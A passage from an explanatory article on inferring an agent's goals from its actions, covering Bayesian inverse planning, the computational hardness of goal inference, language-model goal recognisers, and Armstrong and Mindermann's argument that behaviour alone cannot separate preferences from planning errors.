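If A and B are equally likely at the outset, the probability of A after the step is 0.119 + 0.881m.

| Probability that the walker is short-sighted (m) | Probability of A after the step to R |
|---|---|
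| 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 |

A noisier walker could not produce the lower half of this table, because the probability of A never rises above one half, however low β is. If the walker is short-sighted, the same step is evidence for A, and A becomes the more likely destination when m is above 0.43.

The step also leaves m unchanged, because short-sighted and noisy-rational walkers both take R half the time when averaged over the two destinations. The observer's conclusion about the destination therefore depends on a belief about the walker that this step provides no evidence for or against. If the observer learns some other way that the walker was heading for A, the probability that the walker is short-sighted rises to 0.68 when m is 0.2.

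## What goal inference costs the observer

In the two-road example, the observer has four combinations to weigh, because there are two destinations and two kinds of walker. But the walker might also stop at shops on the way. Each possible stop doubles the number of possible goals, so 20 shops raise it from 2 to 2 × 2^20, or about 2.1 million. An observer who checks the combinations one by one soon runs out of time, and in the worst cases nobody knows a much faster method.

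### Inferring several goals at once

The proof is in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2010). It concerns Bayesian inverse planning, in which the observer models how goals lead to actions and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goals from the actions. In an example from Blokpoel's 2010 thesis of the same title, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble. He goes to the kitchen, rejects a sour apple and eats a candy bar, and she infers that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. If hunger has three levels and he either wants something sweet or doesn't, she has six combinations to compare.

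In the formal problem, the observer knows the possible values of each goal and how likely each action is, given the agent's situation and goals. The observer also sees every situation and action. The task is to find the most probable combination of values, one for each goal.

Blokpoel and colleagues show that a fast method for finding an agent's most probable combination of goals would also quickly solve 3SAT, an NP-hard puzzle, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "G1 is true, or G2 is false, or G3 is false", with at most three variables in each condition. Solving it means determining whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition. In the goal-inference version, each variable stands for a goal that the agent either has or lacks, and each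 condition becomes an action that the agent takes exactly when its goals meet that condition. The observer sees the agent take every action. Only a combination of goals that meets every condition could produce this behaviour, so an observer who could quickly find the most probable combination could solve the puzzle by checking that combination against the conditions.

Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare the running times of two methods at 100,000 steps a second. For an input of size n = 50, a method that needs n² steps takes 25 milliseconds, while one that needs 2^n steps takes about 357 years.

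The proof is about the worst case, but Blokpoel and colleagues found that the task is tractable when the agent has one goal, even if that goal changes over time or has a series of subgoals. Limiting the number of observed actions doesn't help, because a single action can depend on all the goals at once. Observing more actions doesn't help either, since the extra ones may add no information about the goals.

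For goal inference to be tractable, the 2010 proofs require only that the agent pursue few goals at once, but they assume that each goal has a limited number of possible values. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, a 2013 follow-up by Blokpoel and four colleagues, treats that limit as a separate restriction. According to Zeppi and Blokpoel's summary, the observer needs both few goals and few values per goal. With k goals and g values per goal, there are g^k combinations, so three goals with 100 values each give a million, about as many as 20 yes-or-no goals.

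The other sufficient condition is that each goal has few values and the best combination is highly probable. This helps when the goals and actions together had a high probability from the outset, because the observer can then discard unlikely combinations early. Blokpoel's thesis takes the condition to cover behaviour that points clearly to one combination, which is too broad. If the inference problem encodes a 3SAT puzzle with exactly one solution, the observed actions leave only one possible combination of goals, but finding it is still believed to be hard.

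Kwisthout and van Rooij point out in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference* that most forms of approximate inference, like exact inference, are intractable without restrictions on the problem. For example, the number of samples needed for a reliable majority vote can grow exponentially. An approximate answer can also be nearly as probable as the best one but include quite different goals, which is a serious fault if the observer wants to know the agent's goals.

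### Why a long list is easier than it sounds

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* gives a much lower estimate of the observer's work. Suppose there are G candidate goals, and the agent takes T actions and examines at most B states each time it plans. An observer who simulates the agent's planning for every goal does work proportional to G × B × T, so doubling the number of goals doubles the work. With 800 goals, 10 actions and a search budget of 100, the simulation takes at most 800,000 search steps, which is easy for a computer.

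The estimate is consistent with the hardness proof because the two results measure the work against different things. The estimate is based on the number of goals in a complete list, while the proof concerns how the work grows with the length of a short description, such as "any of these 20 shops". Blokpoel's thesis points out that treating every combination as a single goal would turn the hard problem into the easy kind, but the list would be exponentially long.

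The list of possible goals can grow quickly, as it does when someone spells a word with lettered blocks. Nine blocks with different letters can form 623,448 sequences of three to eight letters, and eleven can form about 8.7 million. A dictionary cuts the list to between 150 and 800 English words for the sets of 9 to 11 blocks in the study, but most real situations have no such dictionary.

The estimate also depends on simulating plans with little compute. A fixed search budget guarantees this, but an observer who assumes perfect planning has to solve the agent's own planning problem for every goal, which can be intractable too.

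### Guessing from partial progress

An observer can avoid listing every goal by using the agent's progress to generate candidates. In the block task, the program from *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* uses letter statistics to propose completions of a partly built word, then tests each one by inverse planning. If the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", the program may propose "pink". If the agent next puts "t" on top of "p", the letters still suggest "pink", but an agent spelling that word would be unlikely to cover the block it needed next. The program therefore lowers the probability of "pink" and tends to drop it.

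The version closest to human answers kept at most two words after each action, while exact inference tracked between 145 and 807. That two-word version gave the true word an average probability of about 0.15, and versions that kept more words reached 0.16 to 0.18. The program's guesses overlapped with people's by at most 0.36, but random halves of the 100 participants overlapped with each other by only 0.44.

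This shortcut fails when early progress is misleading. An agent moving letters out of the way may stack them so that they look like the start of a word. In one such case, both people and the two-word program still favoured "atom" and "custom" after several more actions. Exact inference, which considers every word from the start, was less certain early on. The program may also not test a rare or long word, such as "aft" or "banish", until the agent has nearly finished it, if the letter statistics rarely suggest that word.

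### Reconstructing the past from a snapshot

The ranking rule for maps in the first section needs a known starting point, so it doesn't work when the observer sees only where the agent is now. An observer who sees the walker only at R can't tell whether the walker has just set out or is on the way home.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, average over the journeys that could have led to the snapshot. They weight each journey to a goal through the observed position by how likely a noisy-rational agent would be to make it. They then divide that weight by the journey's length, because a snapshot taken at a random moment is less likely to catch the agent at any given point on a long journey.

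An earlier method simulated whole journeys and discarded those that missed the observed position. On a 7-by-7 grid, it used over 300,000 journeys per goal. Chandra and colleagues use 10 samples per goal by working backwards from the observed position, much as graphics programs trace light from a camera back to its source. Their program chooses likely previous steps more often, stops at a random point, and reweights each journey to correct for these choices.

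That 30,000-fold saving overstates the improvement on the small grid. With 10 samples each, the earlier method misplaced about 6 per cent of the probability and the new one about 3 per cent, measured against the new method's answer with 1,000 samples. The gain was much larger when the task was to infer which word someone had been spelling with six blocks. There, the earlier method misplaced 99 per cent and the new one 36 per cent, which is still a substantial error.

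The answer also depends on where the observer thinks the agent could have started, and the work still grows in proportion to the number of listed goals. Failed plans are a bigger difficulty because the method counts only journeys that reach the goal. Once an agent has locked itself away from its gem, the method assigns the true goal a probability of zero.

### Language models as goal recognisers

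A language model can suggest or rank goals without simulating any plans. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on problems with an average of about 14 candidate goals. Each model received the rules, the starting situation, the candidates and some of the agent's actions, but no worked examples, and then scored every candidate. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest score, alone or tied.

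The comparison program uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already performed. The table first gives the percentage of correct answers when different shares of the actions were visible, then the average number of goals tied for first place when only a tenth of the actions were visible.

| Recogniser | 10% seen | 50% seen | All seen | Top goals at 10% |
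|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 0.1 |

When evidence is scarce, GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model, appears to beat the landmark program partly because it returns nearly five goals at once. Someone who picked one of its top goals at random would be right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the landmark program. GPT-4o barely improved when given more actions, and Qwen 3.5 often returned no answer.

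Gusmão and colleagues attribute the differences to how well the models integrate evidence. The amount of reasoning may matter too. GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens, or word fragments, per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model. The models also weren't told that actions could be missing from the record, and some treated the gaps as impossible moves.

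The models made some errors that a planning program would not. They sometimes chose one goal confidently when several fitted equally well, and they tended to neglect candidates in the middle of the list. Their explanations could also contradict their scores. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that no candidate mentioned a certain block, although several did.

The observer can also use the language model only to write the list. In an example from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model produced 20 hypotheses about a character's preferences, and inverse planning weighed them against her actions. This combination gave the highest probability to her true preferences, while the language model alone did not.

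### When the true goal is missing from the list

In the benchmark, the true goal is always among the candidates, and the scoring formulas in the first section are based on the same assumption. If the true goal is missing, rescaling still makes the probabilities of the other goals sum to one, so the observer has to explain the agent's behaviour as a poor attempt at one of them.

Suppose a lane leads from R to a café, C, three units away. The walker steps to R and then turns down the lane. For someone heading for A or B, this wastes six units, three out and three back. As before, the observer thinks the walker is equally likely to be careful (β = 1) or careless (β = 0.1). A careful walker heading for A or B would make this detour with probability 0.002, and a careless one with probability 0.354. An observer who considers only A and B as goals therefore becomes 99 per cent sure that the walker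 is careless, and gives B a probability of 0.55.

Now suppose the observer's list also includes C, with a prior probability of 0.1, and the rest is split equally between A and B. Suppose too that going through R saves two units on the way to C and that passing the lane by mistake would waste six. After the same two moves, C is the most likely goal, at 0.43, and the probability that the walker is careful is 0.31 instead of under 0.01. Much of the walker's apparent carelessness came from leaving café C off the list.

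People seem to consider new goals when the ones they have in mind don't explain an action. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, conclude that when people can't otherwise explain intentional movements, they see the movements themselves as the goal. For example, a walker who keeps circling back to R may want the exercise.

An observer can allow for a missing goal by adding "something else" to the list, but must then decide how someone with an unknown goal would behave. Suppose such a person makes each of the two turns half the time, so the two moves together have a probability of one quarter. If "something else" has a prior of 0.1 and the walker is known to be careful, its probability rises to 0.96. If the walker is as likely to be careless as careful, its probability reaches only 0.24, because bad planning could also explain the detour. An observer who readily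 allows for bad planning will therefore be slower to notice that a goal is missing.

An observer that can interact with the agent can also ask about its goal. The robot system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) keeps an open-ended list of possible goals and asks a clarifying question when it estimates that the answer will justify the interruption.

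## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from planning errors

Suppose the observer has unlimited computing power, a complete list of possible goals and as much time as necessary to watch the agent, but does not know how the agent plans. The agent's goal may not be identifiable, meaning that no amount of observed behaviour would single it out.

The problem is best known from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome a number, so it can also express how much more the walker wants one destination than another. Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from people's choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and count this problem among the main difficulties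 they share.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

The most harmless ambiguity concerns the units of reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that collects rewards indefinitely. An observer who can't tell these reward functions apart loses nothing, because they express the same preferences.

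The problem is more serious if the observer has seen the agent in too few environments. A walker who takes the road through R to B every day may want to reach B, or may enjoy passing through R. The observer could find out by opening a shortcut to B that avoids R and watching whether the walker takes it.

Even if the observer knows that the agent is noisy-rational and knows exactly how often it makes each choice, data from one environment are not enough to identify its reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a proof by Magnac and Thesmar that such data fit a family of reward functions, which differ only by bonuses that cancel out. For example, two of these functions might be identical except that one adds five units for arriving at R and subtracts five for leaving. The walker would choose the same routes under both, unless the environment changed so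 that a journey could end at R.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer can remove this second kind of ambiguity by watching the agent in a small number of environments, provided that the agent plans perfectly and the observer can redesign the environment at will. The exception is an agent whose reward is the same everywhere. Every action is equally good for such an agent, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour the observer sees. Amin and Singh exclude this case by requiring a correct answer only for agents whose reward varies.

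These results all depend on knowing how the agent plans. If the observer does not know this, it faces a third kind of ambiguity, and watching the agent in more environments may not resolve it, because the agent may make mistakes in every one.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a planner-reward pair, written (p, R). The planner p takes in a reward function and produces a policy, which specifies what the agent will do in every possible situation. All of the agent's limits, habits and biases belong to the planner. A pair fits an agent with policy π if

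p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. No real observer knows this much, but the assumption strengthens the negative result, because someone who could already predict every action would learn nothing by watching longer.

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy if the planner is unrestricted. For any reward function R and policy π, the proof uses a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π. The policy therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that cannot produce π from any reward function.

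The two-road example is small enough to list every planner that always makes the same first step for the same destination.

| Planner | First step if bound for A | First step if bound for B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Other road | R |
| Short-sighted | R | Other road |
| Always R | R | R |
| Never R | Other road | Other road |

When the walker steps to R, two planners fit destination A (the short-sighted planner from the end of the second section and the one that always steps to R) and two fit destination B (the sensible planner and the one that always steps to R). If the observer considers all four combinations of planner and destination equally likely, the step provides no evidence about the destination.

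The same balance holds in larger problems. With k possible goals and n possible policies, there are n^k planners, and for each goal, n^(k−1) of them produce the observed policy. An observer who gives every planner the same probability, whatever the goal, therefore learns nothing about the goal from the policy.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the observer needs the probability of the policy given the reward function:

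P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

The behaviour doesn't supply P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that we can't conclude what ought to be from facts about what is without a further assumption.

### How badly a helper could do

The first theorem doesn't establish how much this ignorance matters, because someone who doesn't know the walker's goal might still find a safe way to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that there may be no safe way, using a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive false information about their rewards.

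The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose the helper's behaviour is worth V under R, where the best possible behaviour is worth V_best and the worst V_worst. The helper's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best, is

- V_best − V if the true reward function is R
- V − V_worst if the true reward function is −R

The two regrets add up to V_best − V_worst, the most that anyone could lose under R, so at least one of them is half that amount or more. Applying this to the reward function with the widest gap between best and worst proves the theorem that, whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

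A taxi driver must take the walker to A or B and can't ask which. The right destination is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Always going to A loses 1 if the walker wanted B. Tossing a coin loses 1/2 on average whichever destination is right, and no strategy does better in the worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which has reward. The best hedge is to alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

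This worst-case limit doesn't mean that helpers usually do badly. It also carries over easily from Everitt and colleagues' setting. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put less emphasis on this result and more on their argument that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

### Three explanations that always fit

A natural objection to the first theorem is that the planner in its proof is absurd, since nobody thinks the walker would step to R regardless of what they wanted. Perhaps the observer can rule out such planners using Occam's razor, the principle by which scientists routinely reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones.

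Armstrong and Mindermann answer with three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but say nothing useful about what the agent wants.

| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of the step to R |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The walker wants nothing and simply steps to R |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π selects, 0 for any other | The walker wants to step to R for its own sake |
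| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π selects, 0 for any other | The walker hates stepping to R and always does what they hate |

Each pair produces π. The indifferent planner does so by definition. In every situation, the action that π selects is the only one with a reward of 1, so the greedy planner takes it. The last pair reverses both the reward and the planner's response to it, so the chosen actions stay the same.

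The greedy explanation is not always absurd, since people sometimes conclude that a movement is its own goal when they can't explain it otherwise, as the previous section described. But as a general account of behaviour it rules out mistakes, because it assumes the agent wanted to do whatever it did. A helper who accepted it would never try to improve on the walker's route. A helper who accepted the indifferent explanation would have no reason to help, and one who accepted the anti-greedy explanation would try to stop the walker from doing whatever they were about to do.

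### Why simplicity does not remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A standard way to turn this into a prior is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program.

A program that contains the simplest pair that fits the agent can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more instructions turn π into the indifferent planner and add a reward of zero. The program for the indifferent pair is therefore longer than the program for the simplest pair by at most a constant c, which covers those instructions and doesn't depend on how complicated the agent is. The same construction works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

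The negation of any pair (p, R) is about as simple as the pair itself, for a similar reason. The planner −p responds to each reward function as p would respond to that function's negative, so (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and its program needs only two extra minus signs. For example, a navigation program can store the length of each road as a cost and minimise the total, or store it as a negative reward and maximise the total. Neither version is clearly simpler. But an observer who mistook the stored costs for rewards would conclude that the walker wanted the longest route and repeatedly failed to take it.

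Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these operations briefly. The proofs need some condition like this because anyone can invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and all the others are extremely long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary languages can express the operations in a few lines.

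Armstrong and Mindermann also consider stricter complexity measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. The indifferent pair is still among the simplest, because it runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair looks slower, because it has to compute π's choice once for every action it compares. They avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's code, find π in it and run π directly. They only sketch this proof.

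Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because the greedy planner is very simple and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an explanation in which the agent is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest could still satisfy that requirement.

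### Whether the sensible explanation is complicated

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Preferring simpler pairs would mislead the observer only if the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements about what is a goal and what is a mistake, is more complicated than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they label this a conjecture.

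Part of their argument is that human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, an example of anchoring bias. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this bias is in each situation and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because two of them imply that the agent never makes a mistake and the third that it always does.

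They also argue that people's judgements about rationality contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same actions. People disagree about which choices are rational in well-known gambling puzzles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. How someone divides behaviour into goals and mistakes would therefore reflect their culture and history.

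Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of deriving preferences from behaviour, and nobody has found one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this is only suggestive evidence.

The NIPS reviewer thought the submitted version had not justified the complexity assumption, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing. The reviewer also noted that the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the allowance c, so the result means little unless c is small.

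This matters because each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions with two exits each, so a list of the walker's choices takes 1,000 bits. A program that looks two junctions ahead and heads for B might produce the same choices in 200 bits, given a map. If turning it into an indifferent pair takes 20 more bits, the two explanations are nearly the same length, but the prior makes the sensible one about a million times as probable. The negated pair is a harder case. If it takes only two more bits, the sensible explanation is just four times as probable, and in another language that advantage could disappear.

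### The comparison with physics

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the same argument would defeat Occam's razor in physics, one of its most trusted uses. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws. A degenerate explanation could have no initial conditions and a single law stating that exactly this history occurs, or it could put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation, for the same reason as with the indifferent planner.

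Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics, even though the arguments that the sensible pair is complicated have counterparts there. The true laws of physics may be complicated, they contain information that a list of events doesn't, and physicists have not finished finding them.

Kokotajlo mainly argues that the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. In that case, a program for the indifferent pair would have to contain the sensible planner and reward function to work out what the agent does, so it would be slightly longer. The walker in the town of 1,000 junctions is an example. Evidence that human goals and biases are complicated doesn't count against this possibility, because human behaviour is complicated too. To rule it out, one would have to show that some shorter program generates the same behaviour.

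Armstrong replies that prediction and interpretation are different tasks. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything, and that would complete the work of physics, but an observer who could predict every human action would still have to decide which parts of the behaviour reflected goals and which were mistakes. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* develops this view, describing having preferences as an interpretation that people place on an agent, not a fact about it.

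Kokotajlo responds that physicists want both to make predictions and to work out what would have happened if things had been different. The second task requires separating the laws from the initial conditions. If the only law is that this exact history occurs, then changing the initial conditions changes nothing, and it would imply that publishing nuclear launch codes would have been harmless.

Armstrong also argues that because the sensible pair determines both what the agent does and how far each action falls short of the best one, a program for it must be long enough to produce both. This argument is inconclusive, because if the shortest program for the behaviour already works by running a planner on a reward function, including the information about mistakes adds almost nothing to its length. Armstrong accepts that this is possible, but he takes the absence of any known simple method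 as evidence against it.

Another reply is that many ways of dividing up the behaviour are about equally complex, so it would be a coincidence if the sensible one were the simplest. This reply assumes that being sensible and being simple are unrelated, which Kokotajlo doubts.

Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that simplicity isn't guaranteed to work, but Kokotajlo is right that they haven't shown it fails. Whether it works depends on what generates human behaviour, which is still an open question. For a simulated agent with a known search procedure and goal, the sensible pair of planner and goal may well be the shortest description. But a brain may not contain separate parts for goals and planning, and Kokotajlo himself suspects that simplicity will prove insufficient for that reason.

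The problem of the negated pair holds up better, although it too has critics. A reader commenting on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares the problem with measuring temperature. A scale on which colder things get higher numbers is as simple as the usual one, but some things are hotter than others whichever scale is used. The comparison shows that the ambiguity doesn't make preferences unreal, but a machine that has to maximise temperature would still need information on whether higher readings mean hotter or colder.

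### A complete record still needs a model of mistakes

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without using a measure of simplicity. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

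Models of the person that reproduce such a table exactly are equally accurate, so the observer can't choose between them by testing their predictions. Accuracy also isn't enough for someone who wants to help, because a perfect model of a person's behaviour can only imitate it, including its mistakes. To find the walker a better route, the helper has to know which parts of the walker's behaviour to keep and which to correct. A model of mistakes provides that information, so Christiano regards it as the central part of the problem.

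He expects simple models of mistakes to work in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but they are less likely to work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that a principled theory of what the brain optimises would help, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their goals.

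### Looking inside the agent

The indifferent and sensible pairs predict the same actions but describe different processes, so Armstrong and Mindermann agree that examining how the agent works can help an observer choose between them. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her decision, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this situation.

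An observer who could see the procedure in Alice's head could distinguish them. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the observer knows which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. Variable names might make this clear in a program, but neurons have no such labels.

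In a talk, Armstrong makes the same point with a diagram of an agent in which observations feed into knowledge and preferences, which combine to select an action. If the labels are erased, "knowledge" and "preferences" can be swapped and still fit the connections equally well. When asked whether a richer definition of preferences would help, he agreed that one was necessary. He thinks assumptions about how the parts connect rule out many readings, but not nearly enough.

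Even complete knowledge of a very simple agent can leave its goal open. In an informal version of the theorem, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until someone flips a switch, then presses a second button until someone flips the switch back. The machine may want to press the first button, with the switch forcing it to stop. It may want to press the second, with the switch allowing it to. Or the switch may change what it wants. We already know how the machine works, so people who disagree about its goal are disagreeing about what it means for such a machine to want something.

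### Where the extra assumptions come from

People often agree when they infer someone's goals. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong suggests this is because humans share a mental capacity for interpreting one another. Two observers with similar capacities will reach similar conclusions, and the person they are watching will often agree, because people use the same capacity to understand themselves. This makes human judgements useful in familiar situations, but those judgements depend on the observers' assumptions as well as the behaviour they see.

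Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer can't derive these assumptions from observations alone. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives as examples the assumptions that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often fail to think of options they have never seen.

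A critic in the discussion of the button example thinks a few obvious assumptions may be enough to separate goals from planning errors. For example, if someone picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, we can reasonably reject any reward function under which they wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replies that excluding a particular reward function is easy, but there are so many others that the observer may end up specifying the right answer by hand. Neither has shown how many assumptions are necessary.

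Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem either. When someone on the sofa says that they ought to be exercising, most listeners infer that the person wants to exercise but is failing to. But speaking is also behaviour, and under the greedy explanation, the person wanted to say those words. The listener has to assume that people usually mean what they say, while recognising exceptions such as jokes and dishonest political speeches.

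In Armstrong's optimistic case, a program given a few labelled examples of goals and biases could understand the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In his pessimistic case, goals and biases are too entangled for examples to separate them. He notes that anchoring is formally very close to a preference of taste. If someone pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number, an observer could call this a mistake, or say that the person values chocolate more after seeing high numbers.

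### What this means for a single step

The theorem also applies to an observer who sees only part of one route, because that observer has much less information than the theorem assumes. It only rules out inference that makes no assumptions about the planner. Every method in the earlier sections makes one: that waste is unlikely, that errors are random, or that the agent's search is limited.

Suppose the observer gives the sensible planner in the two-road example a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three 0.1. The step to R then has a probability of 0.8 if the walker is going to B and 0.2 if they are going to A, so after seeing it the observer gives B a probability of 0.8. Seeing the walker step to R on a thousand mornings would not change that probability, as long as the walker kept the same planner and destination.

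The observer could instead wait to see where the walker stops. If the walker stops at A, most people would conclude that A was the goal. This relies on another assumption about the planner, that people generally get where they mean to go. That is usually a safe assumption for someone walking through a town, but it fails for the agent in the gem maze, which stops because it has locked itself away from the gem it wants.

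## Observations and assumptions that make the goal recoverable

Assuming that people usually get where they mean to go helps the observer because it rules out some planners. The impossibility theorem applies only when the observer rules out none, so restricting the possible planners may make more of the goal identifiable. The observer can assume a limit on how badly the agent plans, or learn how it plans by watching it in a new environment or on a trip whose destination the observer already knows.

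### A cap on waste

One simple restriction is that the agent never wastes more than a fixed amount, whatever its goal. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, build their model on such a cap. If the cap is b, the observer drops goal G as soon as

(cost so far) + (cheapest cost from here to G) > (cheapest cost from the start to G) + b

The observer rules out a goal once its wasted cost exceeds the cap. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 rule is the case where b is zero.

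The step to R wastes two units if the walker is heading for A. If waste is capped at 1 unit, the observer can rule out A immediately, without β or a prior. If the cap is 2 or more, both destinations remain possible and the observer learns nothing from the step.

The cap covers waste from any cause, including random slips and limited search. But it has to be high enough to allow the worst plan the agent actually makes. If a short-sighted walker steps to R on the way to A, a cap of 1 would rule out A, the true destination. No finite cap is high enough for the agent that locks itself away from its gem, because no remaining plan reaches the gem.

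A cap can also eliminate every goal on the list. The observer then knows that the cap is too low, the assumed costs are wrong, or the true goal is missing from the list. An observer who instead assigns the listed goals probabilities that always sum to one gets no such warning, because the probabilities can't all be zero.

### Rooms that make goals show early

An observer that controls the environment can arrange it so that different goals soon require different actions. Researchers call this goal recognition design. Keren and colleagues measure an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take while its behaviour still fits at least two goals. A lower number is better for the observer.

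Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, where passengers move one square at a time. A passenger who wastes no steps can take three before the observer can tell which gate they want. A barrier just inside the entrance forces passengers to turn left or right immediately, which reduces those three steps to zero. This works only if passengers have fewer than two steps to spare, since someone with two can step the wrong way and come back.

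*Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) analyzes a different hall, where the worst case is four steps if passengers are efficient. A single barrier again reduces it to zero. If passengers may waste two steps, the worst case is six with or without that barrier, but three barriers reduce it to zero.

Raising the cap never reveals the goal sooner, because every path possible under the lower cap is still possible. An observer who sets a generous cap to be safe therefore has to wait longer or change the environment more.

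The 2015 method finds the worst case by giving an ordinary planning program two imaginary agents with different goals. Each agent's plan must be exactly as long as its shortest plan plus its cap, with idle steps at the end if necessary. The program minimizes the total number of actions, counting each action the agents take together as slightly less than if they took it separately. The resulting plan keeps them together for as long as possible, so the number of steps before they separate is the worst case.

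Keren and colleagues tested redesign on pairs of goals in four domains. They allowed the agent up to four wasted steps and the program up to four action removals, or two of each in the logistics domain. Within an hour per problem, the program improved the worst case in 35 per cent of block-stacking problems and 87 per cent of logistics problems, with the two grid domains in between. The average improvement ranged from 1.3 steps for block stacking to 4.5 for logistics. The program finished checking all possible changes in only 23 to 58 per cent of problems, depending on the domain, so better designs may exist for the rest.

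### When the walker turns back

Suppose the walker goes to R, only a few paces away, stops, and returns to the start. Methods based on wasted effort give little evidence about the intended destination, because the walker is back at the start and has wasted the same small amount of effort for either one.

At R, a noisy-rational walker faces the original choice again. Turning back saves two units if the destination is A and wastes two if it is B, so this walker turns back with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. A short-sighted walker is at R only if they are heading for A. From there they can see that the road winds, and let us say that they then turn back for certain. If m is again the prior probability that the walker is short-sighted,

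P(R, then back | A) = 0.105(1 − m) + m

P(R, then back | B) = 0.105(1 − m)

The 0.105 is 0.119 × 0.881, the probability that a noisy-rational walker makes both moves, which is the same for both destinations.

| Prior probability of short sight (m) | P(A) after the step to R | P(A) after turning back | Probability of short sight after turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 |
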